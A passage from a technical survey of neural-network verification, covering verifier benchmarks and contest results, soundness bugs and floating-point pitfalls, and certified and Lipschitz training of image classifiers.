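A change to a single pixel is easy to handle because convolution limits how many units it can affect. The first two layers of VGG-16 have 3.2 million units each, with 64 at every position. Each unit in the first layer depends on a window of 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 units in that layer. It can affect 1,600 in the second. All the other units keep their exact values, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. The affected region grows in later layers, but the effect of one pixel is often too weak to change whether a unit is active.

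*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) supports this. An attack that changed one pixel after another had to change more pixels to fool VGG-16 than to fool a classifier of small photographs, which the paper attributes to VGG-16's larger input images and greater depth. Specifications that let only a few pixels vary are thus more likely to hold for VGG-16, as well as easier to prove. The analysis took about 25 seconds per pixel. At that speed, one pass over all 50,176 pixels of a single photograph would take about two weeks and would not cover cases where two pixels change together.

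The 138 million parameters add less difficulty than one might expect, because about 103 million of them are in one matrix, which connects the last convolutional block to 4,096 units. This matrix takes up memory, but most bounding methods other than interval bounds handle a linear layer exactly.

An earlier paper, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), reports proofs of robustness for the same network, VGG-16, and for the larger VGG-19. The researchers took an image and an attacked version of it, and let the strength of the attack vary within a narrow range. Every pixel may change, but they all change together because only the attack's strength varies. Neither this result nor the later one shows that an ordinary ImageNet classifier withstands independent changes of even one brightness step in every pixel.

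### A large input is no obstacle to refutation

The Collins Aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs, more than the 921,600 of the runway camera. It is the only network in the table with an input of that size, and α,β-CROWN solved all six instances. So did Vibecheck, PyRAT and a fourth verifier, n2v. (On Collins's smaller networks for remaining component life, α,β-CROWN solved all 62 instances.)

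However, all six answers were refutations. A refutation needs only one counterexample image, whereas a proof needs bounds that cover the whole set of images. The results therefore do not show that any verifier could prove a true specification for a network with so many inputs.

On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal contest entry, refuted 33 instances, as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved none, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of this gap.

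### Undecided units

A large network with few undecided ReLUs can be easier to verify than a small one with many. The contest's ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided ReLUs by rewriting a network to have more of them without changing the function it computes.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always active and outputs $z$. But one can also write

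$$z=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z).$$

The right side equals the left side for every $z$, but it contains two ReLUs whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. The verifier must approximate or split both. The ReluSplitter benchmark allows verifiers three times as long for the rewritten networks and also includes some original networks. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, which cannot split, solved 52.

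Undecided units are an even bigger problem in the binarised traffic-sign networks. Binarisation restricts weights, activations or both to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy in small devices. A binarised activation outputs only the sign of its input. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output is uncertain by 0.01. A sign unit with the same input range can output −1 or 1, so its output is uncertain by 2. Tighter input bounds reduce this uncertainty only when they settle the sign.

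No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign specifications, which cover image changes of five sizes, from 1 to 15. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the specifications, mostly within seconds. The published run times seem to list the five sizes in order for each image. If so, eight of the nine unsolved specifications cover the smallest change, and these are the most likely to be true. The table therefore does not show whether these networks are robust to small changes.

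### More inputs, more layers and attention

Adding inputs makes a specification harder to prove even if the network is linear. In an $L_\infty$ ball, the variable part of a linear bound is $\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|$, with one term for each input that may vary. Suppose every coefficient $a_i$ in a bound for VGG-16 had magnitude 0.01, and $\varepsilon=1/255$. Letting one input value vary would change the bound by 0.00004, and letting all 150,528 vary would change it by 5.9. An attacker can add up the same small effects, so with a fixed $\varepsilon$, a larger image makes the specification more likely to be false, not just harder to prove.

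Conversely, a verifier can do well on an image network if few inputs vary. The CCTSDB detector has only two free inputs, and four verifiers solved all 39 of its instances.

Looseness also multiplies with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show that interval widths grow by a factor of roughly $\rho^k$ over $k$ layers, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the matrix of absolute weights (the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix eventually stretches a vector). In their digit classifiers, the loss from using intervals was below one ten-millionth in the shallowest network, which needed no intervals between its split layers. The two deeper networks did need them, and the loss rose from 5.6 in one to 792 in the other, a factor of about 12 per layer.

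More layers do not always make proofs harder to obtain. In the ImageStar experiments, the deeper networks seemed more robust than the shallow ones. When the input set is very small, this robustness can matter more than the looser bounds that come with extra layers.

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU layers because it involves products and softmax. The contest's two transformers have only two and three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) in each. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a number computed from the uncertain input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 transformer instances unsolved. With the same time limit, it left 40 of 200 unsolved for ResNets with about 40 times as many parameters.

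Attention may not explain the whole difference. The designers trained the transformers mainly on attacked images, but they trained the ResNets with CROWN's bounds, and training with those bounds makes proofs easier. One lower-ranked verifier, ACT, reported that it proved all 200 transformer instances in about a second each, but the contest has no way to check a proof when nobody has a counterexample.

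### Memory

During branch and bound, α-CROWN's slopes take up more memory than the weights because the verifier needs a set of slopes for every case it processes at once. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured 1.5 megabytes for the weights and about 1.5 gigabytes for the slopes for 4,096 cases.

Processing 512 cases at once instead of 4,096 cut peak memory use from 1,537 to 212 megabytes. Each case thus needs about 0.37 megabytes, so a 24-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about 65,000. Processing fewer cases at once, however, loses some of the speed that makes the search practical.

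Larger networks can reach the memory limit before any splitting. For the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet, the slopes took more than 4 gigabytes in the first pass, while the weights took less than 100 megabytes. One of the contest's small transformers has 0.3 megabytes of weights, but memory use peaked at 1,020 megabytes after ten rounds of search.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried to spread the work over two graphics processors, using two techniques from the training of large models. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits each matrix so that each processor stores half of it and does half the calculation. For a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In deeper networks, however, exact CROWN bounds for the hidden units would require the processors to exchange data at every step. The researchers used intervals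 there instead, which keep the bounds sound but can make them too loose to be useful. This caused the loss of 792 in the six-layer classifier.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs the matrix, and then deletes it again. Since the calculation itself does not change, the bounds were identical to those from one processor, down to the last bit. For a network with $d$ layers of $h$ units, $P$ processors, and $C$ coefficient matrices in memory at the same time, the approximate peaks, counted in stored numbers, are:

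| Method | Peak per processor |
|---|---|
| One processor | $(d+C)h^2$ |
| Tensor parallelism | $(d+C)h^2/P$ |
| Fully sharded | $(d/P+1+C)h^2$ |

With $d=4$ and $C=2$, full sharding over two processors reduces the peak from $6h^2$ to $5h^2$, or 17%. Adding more processors could not reduce the peak below $3h^2$, because every processor still needs one full weight matrix and all the coefficients. The measured savings were larger than this rough formula predicts, at 33 to 39% for layers of 4,096 or 8,192 units, partly because sharding also avoided some overhead. For layers of 1,024 units or fewer, the savings were negligible.

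Neither technique solves the problem of the slopes. Full sharding during branch and bound slightly raised peak memory per processor, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes for the digit classifier and from 4,611 to 4,642 for the larger ResNet, because the data exchange needed more memory than dividing the weights saved. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore propose dividing the slopes next, and testing four or eight processors.

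Full-size detectors are much further from being verifiable. Liu and colleagues estimated that bounding a full-size YOLO network would take 5,000 gigabytes of memory. Even if the work could be divided perfectly, that would fill more than 200 of the contest's 24-gigabyte processors.

### What timeouts cost

Networks that fit into memory can still take too long to verify. The certified-training benchmark grew out of a larger experiment by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, which Ladner and colleagues describe. He trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

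Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out, or 5%. They took up

$$2{,}994\times1{,}000\ \text{s}=2{,}994{,}000\ \text{s}\approx 832\ \text{hours},$$

almost 35 days on one machine, without a single answer. For comparison, the time limits of all 3,618 instances in the contest add up to 147.5 hours per verifier.

The timeouts were very unevenly distributed. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The wide networks have more units per layer than the standard ones.

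| Images and $\varepsilon$ | Timeouts, standard network | Timeouts, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row but made no difference in the second. The larger perturbation produced fewer timeouts, although it is harder to withstand. Kaulen trained a separate network for each perturbation size, and training for a larger one can leave fewer ReLUs undecided. Such training also lowers accuracy, and an image the network misclassifies even without a perturbation needs no search.

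Timeouts also leave a network's robustness uncertain. For the wide network in the first row, α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of the test images robust and timed out on 14.3%, so the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Raising the limit to 10,000 seconds could take up to 8,317 hours for the 2,994 unsolved properties. Each split turns one case into two, so if every case had to be split again, checking ten times as many cases would allow only about three more levels of splitting.

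## Errors in verifiers and differences in the deployed network

A verifier that times out leaves a property undecided. A false proof is worse because it may lead an engineer to approve a faulty network. The methods described so far are sound in theory, but the program that implements them may contain a bug or round numbers in the wrong direction. Even a correct proof about the network in the file may not hold on the aircraft if the aircraft's computer calculates the network's outputs differently.

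Rounding matters most when a bound is close to the threshold. A computed lower bound of 0.00000001 on a margin proves the specification only if the total rounding error is smaller than that. A program can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the contest report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT claim soundness under rounding for runs on a CPU, but not on GPUs, which most entries used.

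### Planting counterexamples

Testing a verifier for false proofs requires a false specification with a counterexample that the tester knows but the verifier's initial attack misses. If the attack finds the counterexample, the verifier never reaches the proof stage, where the bug may be. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to have such hidden counterexamples.

For half of the images in a dataset, the researchers chose a random altered image inside the perturbation set and a random wrong class. They trained the network to assign that class to the altered image while correctly classifying any other altered images that an attack found nearby. Because these goals conflict, they adjusted the training in two ways. Training stopped favouring the wrong class once it led by a small margin, because a large lead makes the planted counterexample easier for attacks to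 find. Training also reused attacked images from several recent rounds, since training against a new one often undid the resistance to earlier ones. The researchers then ran a stronger attack and dropped the images for which it found a counterexample. The other half of the images have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every specification is false.

The benchmark contains 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples. These counterexamples revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, one of the benchmark's designers, also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

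A single "proved" on any of the 206 images means the verifier has a bug, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a verifier that always answers "unknown" also passes. Tools may also find the hidden counterexamples. In the 60-instance version included in the 2026 contest, SuperSimple's basic attack found none, but α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

### Networks that are robust by construction

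The opposite error is to report a counterexample where none exists. To test for it, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 instances whose specifications are true by design. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same value $s$ with different constants $b>c$. Whatever $s$ is,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+c)\ge 0 .$$

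The score of the correct class is a positive constant plus an average of such differences, and all other scores are zero, so the correct class always has the highest score. This is hard to prove with methods that treat the ReLUs separately. For example, if $s$ lies between −1 and 1, $b=0.5$ and $c=0$, interval bounds allow a difference as low as −1.

Another construction uses a mixed-integer solver to compute the distance $r$ from an image to its nearest counterexample, then sets $\varepsilon$ to $0.999r$. The solver rounds, so these specifications are less certain to be true than those that follow from a formula. Several of the five verifiers tested reported counterexamples to true specifications, often because of numerical tolerances in cases like these. Users can catch most such errors by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

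Setting $\varepsilon$ slightly above $r$ makes the specification false, and this exposed a more dangerous fault in one popular verifier, which mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported false proofs. Specifications for classifiers with more than two classes normally contain such conditions. The developers have since corrected the bug.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Eight of the thirteen contest entries gave at least one incorrect result in the main track:

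| Verifier | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most benchmarks it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted digit images, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
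| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with invalid or missing counterexamples, so these figures do not show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single error was almost certainly a faulty counterexample, because no tool produced a valid counterexample for that instance, and a proof could not have been shown to be false without one.

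SobolBox shows that the contest's penalties are a weak test of a verifier's soundness. It samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of those it finds violates the specification. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but the contest credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

The contest also changed how it checks counterexamples. In earlier years it accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so a true specification could be treated as violated. In the worked example with a maximum output of 2, the specification $f\le 2.00005$ is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 1) would count as a violation, so one tool could earn points for proving the specification and another for refuting it.

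Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The reference run uses rounded numbers, so the verdict on a very close case can still depend on the software version.

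### Two hundred proofs for the vision transformers

The contest results don't show whether ACT's 200 reported proofs for the two small vision transformers are correct. α,β-CROWN had the next most, with 123. No entry found a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers, the α,β-CROWN team, had filtered the images using an attack with 1,000 random restarts. A program that printed "proved" without calculating anything would have earned the same score as ACT. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the designers' warning that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

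There are reasons to be suspicious of ACT's result. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proofs for all instances of a transformer benchmark, but according to Zhou, Shen and colleagues, these later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT also proved far fewer specifications than α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 ResNets, 35 against 127. But all 200 specifications may be true, and ACT may have better bounds for attention than its rivals. ACT also has a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds.

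One valid counterexample to a property that ACT had verified would show that ACT is unsound. Transformers with hidden counterexamples would be a fair test, but the contest's version of SoundnessBench has no transformers, and ACT did not enter the contest.

### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about a deployed network, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue. Verifiers bound the output that exact arithmetic would give. Deployed networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic,

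$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1,$$

because $2^{53}+1$ needs one more binary digit than the format can hold.

Suppose a verifier adds the terms in the second order. Every step is exact, so even with careful rounding its interval contains only 1, and it proves that the output is at least 0.5. If the deployed network adds them in the first order, it outputs 0. Interval arithmetic in the first order gives a range from 0 to 2, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier uses the same fixed order and number format as the deployed network. If the hardware may use any order, the interval misses a possible output for some inputs and orders. Parallel processors often change the order from run to run.

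To show that this matters, they built networks containing switches based on such sums. A switch detects the order or precision of the calculation, so the network can behave normally under verification and swap its classes in deployment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly.

This attack requires someone who can set the weights and knows the hardware. Ordinary networks rarely add 1 to a number as large as $2^{53}$, so their deployed and exact outputs should usually be close. This reduces the danger for a network from a trusted source but does not repair the proof. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which reordering the operations was enough to produce adversarial inputs.

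Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it still analyses a network that computes without rounding. Making the deployed computer carry out operations in a fixed order helps if the verifier follows the same order. Fixed-point arithmetic also helps. Its numbers are evenly spaced, so its rounding error has a known limit, and its sums do not depend on the order unless they overflow.

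Engineers can also allow for every order at once. The computed sum of $n$ terms $t_i$ differs from the exact sum by at most about

$$(n-1)\,u\sum_i|t_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit and $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For the three terms above the limit is about 4, which would reveal the switch. For 1,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic whose sizes add up to 100, it is only 0.006. If all such errors together change each class score by at most $\delta$, a proof that the margin exceeds $2\delta$ also holds for the deployed network. The hard part is finding a useful $\delta$, because error limits grow from layer to layer much as interval bounds do.

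### Quantised and disturbed weights

Engineers often quantise a network, which means that they store its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. If the weights of a layer span a range $R$ and each is rounded to the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced values, no weight moves by more than about

$$\frac{R}{2^{b+1}} .$$

For eight bits this is 0.2% of the range. A proof for the original weights does not cover the rounded ones.

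Tumlin and colleagues treat rounding as a perturbation of the weights. Their method, ModelStar, gives each weight an interval and computes the outputs that weights within those intervals can produce. For a fixed image and one perturbed layer, the calculation for that layer is exact. If every weight can move by up to $\delta$, a unit with inputs $x_j$ can move by up to $\delta\sum_j|x_j|$. With 256 inputs of 0.5 each and $\delta=0.001$, this is 0.128. The method must again approximate the later ReLUs. If the image varies too, it must also bound products of uncertain weights and uncertain inputs, the same difficulty that arises in attention layers.

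For a digit classifier with five hidden layers and a perturbation of 0.2% in the fourth, ModelStar proved that the class stays correct for 69 of 100 images and left the other 31 undecided. An earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. The test perturbed one layer at a time, whereas quantisation normally rounds every layer, so the result does not certify an eight-bit network. Perturbing several layers, or wide ones, makes the calculation much slower.

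If the rounded weights are known, verifying the network that contains them is usually simpler than using weight intervals. Intervals are more useful when the final values are uncertain, for example because of hardware faults. Neither approach covers rounding during the calculation itself, and Tumlin and colleagues do not yet model fixed-point inference.

### Proofs that another program can check

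A verifier can also save the reasons for its verdict in a file, called a certificate, that a much simpler program can check. For the specification $f\le 2.5$ in the worked example, the certificate would list the three cases of the search and a few multipliers for each. When both units are active, $f=2x_1$, and multiplying $x_1\le 1$ by 2 gives $f\le 2$. When the first unit is inactive, $f\le 0.5x_1-0.5x_2+1$, and adding half of $x_1\le 1$ to half of $-x_2\le 1$ gives $f\le 2$. In the remaining case, $f=x_1+x_2$, and both multipliers are 1, which also gives $f\le 2$.

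The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each line lies above its ReLU, and that the arithmetic is right. These checks do not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so the method works for any case that a linear program can prove infeasible.

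Certificates can be large. β-CROWN's searches on small colour photographs averaged about 208,000 branches, which means roughly 100,000 final cases. If each case needed 0.37 megabytes of slopes, as in the digit classifier that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured, the certificate would take 37 gigabytes. Saving only the index of the ReLU at each split would take less than a megabyte, but the checker would then have to find good slopes itself.

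Checking needs only one bound calculation per final case, while the search also bounds all the intermediate cases and tunes the slopes over many steps. But a trustworthy checker has to use exact fractions or careful rounding, which is far slower per operation than ordinary arithmetic on a graphics processor, so checking may still take longer than the search.

Proof-producing verifiers exist, but Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that each works only with a specific base verifier. The contest does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

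Vibecheck, the AI-written runner-up in the contest, strengthens the case for certificates. It reported 1,947 proofs in the main track and received no penalties, a better record than many older tools. But some of those proofs could still be false without another tool having refuted them, and few people are likely to inspect the code line by line. The same is true of large verifiers written by people, and SoundnessBench found bugs in three of those. With a certificate, only the small checker has to be correct, so it matters much less who or what wrote the verifier.

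### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the exact network file, the specification, and the verifier's version and settings, so that someone else can repeat the run. The file should contain the weights that will be used in flight, after any quantisation. The developer should also state the number format and order of operations on the target computer, and whether the order can change between runs.

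A verifier that reports "proved" should also report the margin it established. A margin of 0.5 leaves room for rounding, but a margin of 0.00001 is of little use unless the developer can show that each deployed score differs from the exact one by less than half that margin.

A second verifier is worth running if it shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the library auto_LiRPA, so one bug could cause the same false proof in both. The assessor should also ask how the verifier performed on instances with known answers that use the same types of layer as the network being verified, since good results on ReLU networks are weak evidence that it handles attention layers correctly.

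The developer can also check for these problems without a counterexample, by running the deployed network on thousands of images from the perturbation set and comparing every hidden value with the limits the verifier computed for it. This takes little compute. If a value falls outside its limits by more than rounding can explain, either the verifier has a bug or the deployed network differs from the one the verifier analysed.

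For the most critical properties, the assessor should request a certificate and check it with a program written by a different team. If the verifier cannot produce a certificate, the proof depends on the version of the verifier used, and the developer should repeat the proof whenever someone finds a soundness bug in that version.

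## Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also make proofs easier by changing how they train the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared two ways of training the same seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for $\varepsilon=2/255$. Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, gave a standard accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 88.2%. The network still classified 73.3% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. It may well be robust on most of the test images, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500. Certified training, which also uses guaranteed bounds, lowered the standard accuracy to 81.6% but raised the certified share to 64.4%.

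### Bounds inside the training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an image. For a classifier with correct class $c$, the usual loss is

$$\ell(x)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{\,f_j(x)-f_c(x)}\Big),$$

which falls as the margin grows. Training for robustness should reduce the largest loss in the perturbation set, but computing that exactly is as hard as verification. An attack finds one bad image, whose loss $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ can't exceed the worst case. Interval bounds give a guaranteed lower limit on each difference $f_c-f_j$, and inserting these limits into the formula gives a loss $\ell_{\text{bound}}$ that can't be below the worst case.

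De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mix the two in a method called MTL-IBP:

$$\ell_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{bound}},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Suppose there are two classes, the attack finds an image with a margin of 1, and the interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −1. The two losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the mixture is 0.41. The true worst-case loss could be higher than 0.41, but this does no harm because a verifier produces the proof after training, and the proof does not depend on the loss.

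Useful values of $\alpha$ can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a similar loss. Standard accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ decreased. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed once $\alpha$ fell below a certain point. Researchers also start training with $\varepsilon=0$ and increase it gradually, which keeps early training stable.

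### Why loose bounds train well

One would expect tighter bounds to give better networks, but intervals, the loosest bounds in common use, have worked best. Melis and colleagues cite research that blames the tighter bounds for making the loss jump. The worked example with two ReLUs shows how this can happen. Add a constant $b$ to the input of each ReLU:

$$z_1=x_1+x_2+b,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2+b .$$

If $b=-0.01$, CROWN uses the flat lower line for each ReLU and gives a lower bound of 0 for the output. If $b=0.01$, it uses the sloping line and gives −1.98. Changing $b$ by 0.02 therefore moves the bound by almost 2. Training takes small steps chosen as if the loss were smooth, so such jumps lead to bad steps. The interval method gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases, and its upper bound moves only from 3.98 to 4.02.

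Training can also remove much of the looseness in the interval bounds. These bounds do not account for the partial cancellation of $x_2$ between the two units, so a loss based on them penalises weights that rely on such cancellation. The trained network has fewer of these weights, so its bounds are tighter. Having fewer of them also leaves the network with less freedom to fit the images, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy.

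De Palma and colleagues found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely does not necessarily give a better combination of standard and certified accuracy.

### Accuracies of certified networks

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers in the 2026 contest's certified-training benchmark. The table compares the best of them, according to Ladner and colleagues, with other recent ReLU networks, including some from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

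| Images and $\varepsilon$ ($L_\infty$) | Source | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ladner and colleagues (wide network) | 41.89% | 28.35% |
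| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Melis et al. and De Palma use distillation, in which a new network learns partly from the outputs or hidden values of an existing network, in this case an attack-trained one. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin between class scores grows, so training never stops pushing the scores apart, whereas distillation sets a finite target. If the existing network gives "ship" a probability of 80% and "truck" 20%, the target margin between them is $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. Melis et al. suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

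Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the oldest of these methods, a 2018 method that uses interval bounds without attacks, and compared it with newer ones. At 8/255 it reached 50.98% standard accuracy and 35.35% certified accuracy, only half a point below the best certified accuracy in the table for that size. At 2/255 it certified only 55.99%, so the newer methods have helped much more there.

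Some published figures are also too high because researchers commonly use the test set to choose their training settings. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

### A certificate from a single number

A different approach is to limit how strongly the whole network can react to any change. A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

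$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,x' .$$

For a classifier, this gives a certified $L_2$ radius in a few lines. Let $m$ be the margin at image $x$, let $\delta$ be a change to the image, and let $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$. The difference between the score of class $c$ and that of a rival $j$ changes by $\Delta_c-\Delta_j$. For a given length of $\Delta$, the drop is largest when $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_j$ are equal and opposite, so

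$$\Delta_c-\Delta_j\ \ge\ -\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2\ \ge\ -\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The class therefore stays the same as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other norms. With a margin of 4 and $L=2$, the radius is $4/2.83\approx1.41$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that once $L$ is known, the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. Almost every network has a finite $L$, except those with attention, whose products let the slope grow without limit. However, finding a constant small enough to be useful is difficult.

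The standard bound is the product of the layers' norms, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU does not raise the bound, since it never increases a difference. Ten layers of norm 2 give $L=2^{10}=1{,}024$, and a margin of 4 then certifies a radius of only 0.0028. Changing one entry by a single brightness step moves the image by 0.0039, so this certificate does not cover any eight-bit image except the original.

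### Keeping every layer at norm 1

Dividing each matrix by its norm would make $L=1$, but it would usually shrink the margins too. Suppose a layer leaves one coordinate unchanged and multiplies another by a quarter. Its norm is 1, but after ten such layers the second coordinate is about a million times smaller and no longer affects the result. Designers therefore want orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and satisfy $W^\top W=I$.

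One way to get them is the Cayley transform,

$$W=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A),\qquad A^\top=-A .$$

$W$ stays orthogonal however training changes $A$. For instance, $A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ makes $W$ a rotation by 90 degrees. Another method, AOL, rescales an ordinary matrix so that its norm can't exceed 1, and training tends to bring the result close to orthogonal.

These conversions add computation to each training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation. Because the rotation is small, a few terms of a series approximate it well. A correction that takes more computation removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

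Hu and colleagues prove that a convolutional filter acting on one channel and wrapping around at the image edges preserves all lengths only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. ReLU can also shorten a vector, for example by turning (3, −4), of length 5, into (3, 0), of length 3. The network instead takes the absolute value of some channels, which preserves the length.

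This kind of certificate depends on the norms actually being 1. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a norm of 1.001, $L$ could be as high as 1.033, and every radius would have to shrink by about 3%.

### Results up to ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet (2025). Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

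| Images and $L_2$ radius | Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, artificial images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | LipNeXt, artificial images | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, artificial images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
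| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has over 500 times as many parameters as the bigger CIFAR-100 ResNet in the 2026 contest, and it can certify an image without a search. But size alone brings limited gains. On ImageNet, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of BRONet, which is 23 times smaller but was also trained on artificial images.

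The radii also allow only small changes when the change is spread over the whole image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 entries of an ImageNet picture, a change of length 36/255 moves each entry by less than a tenth of a brightness step, and a change of length 1 moves each by two thirds of a step. The certificates also cover larger changes confined to a few pixels.

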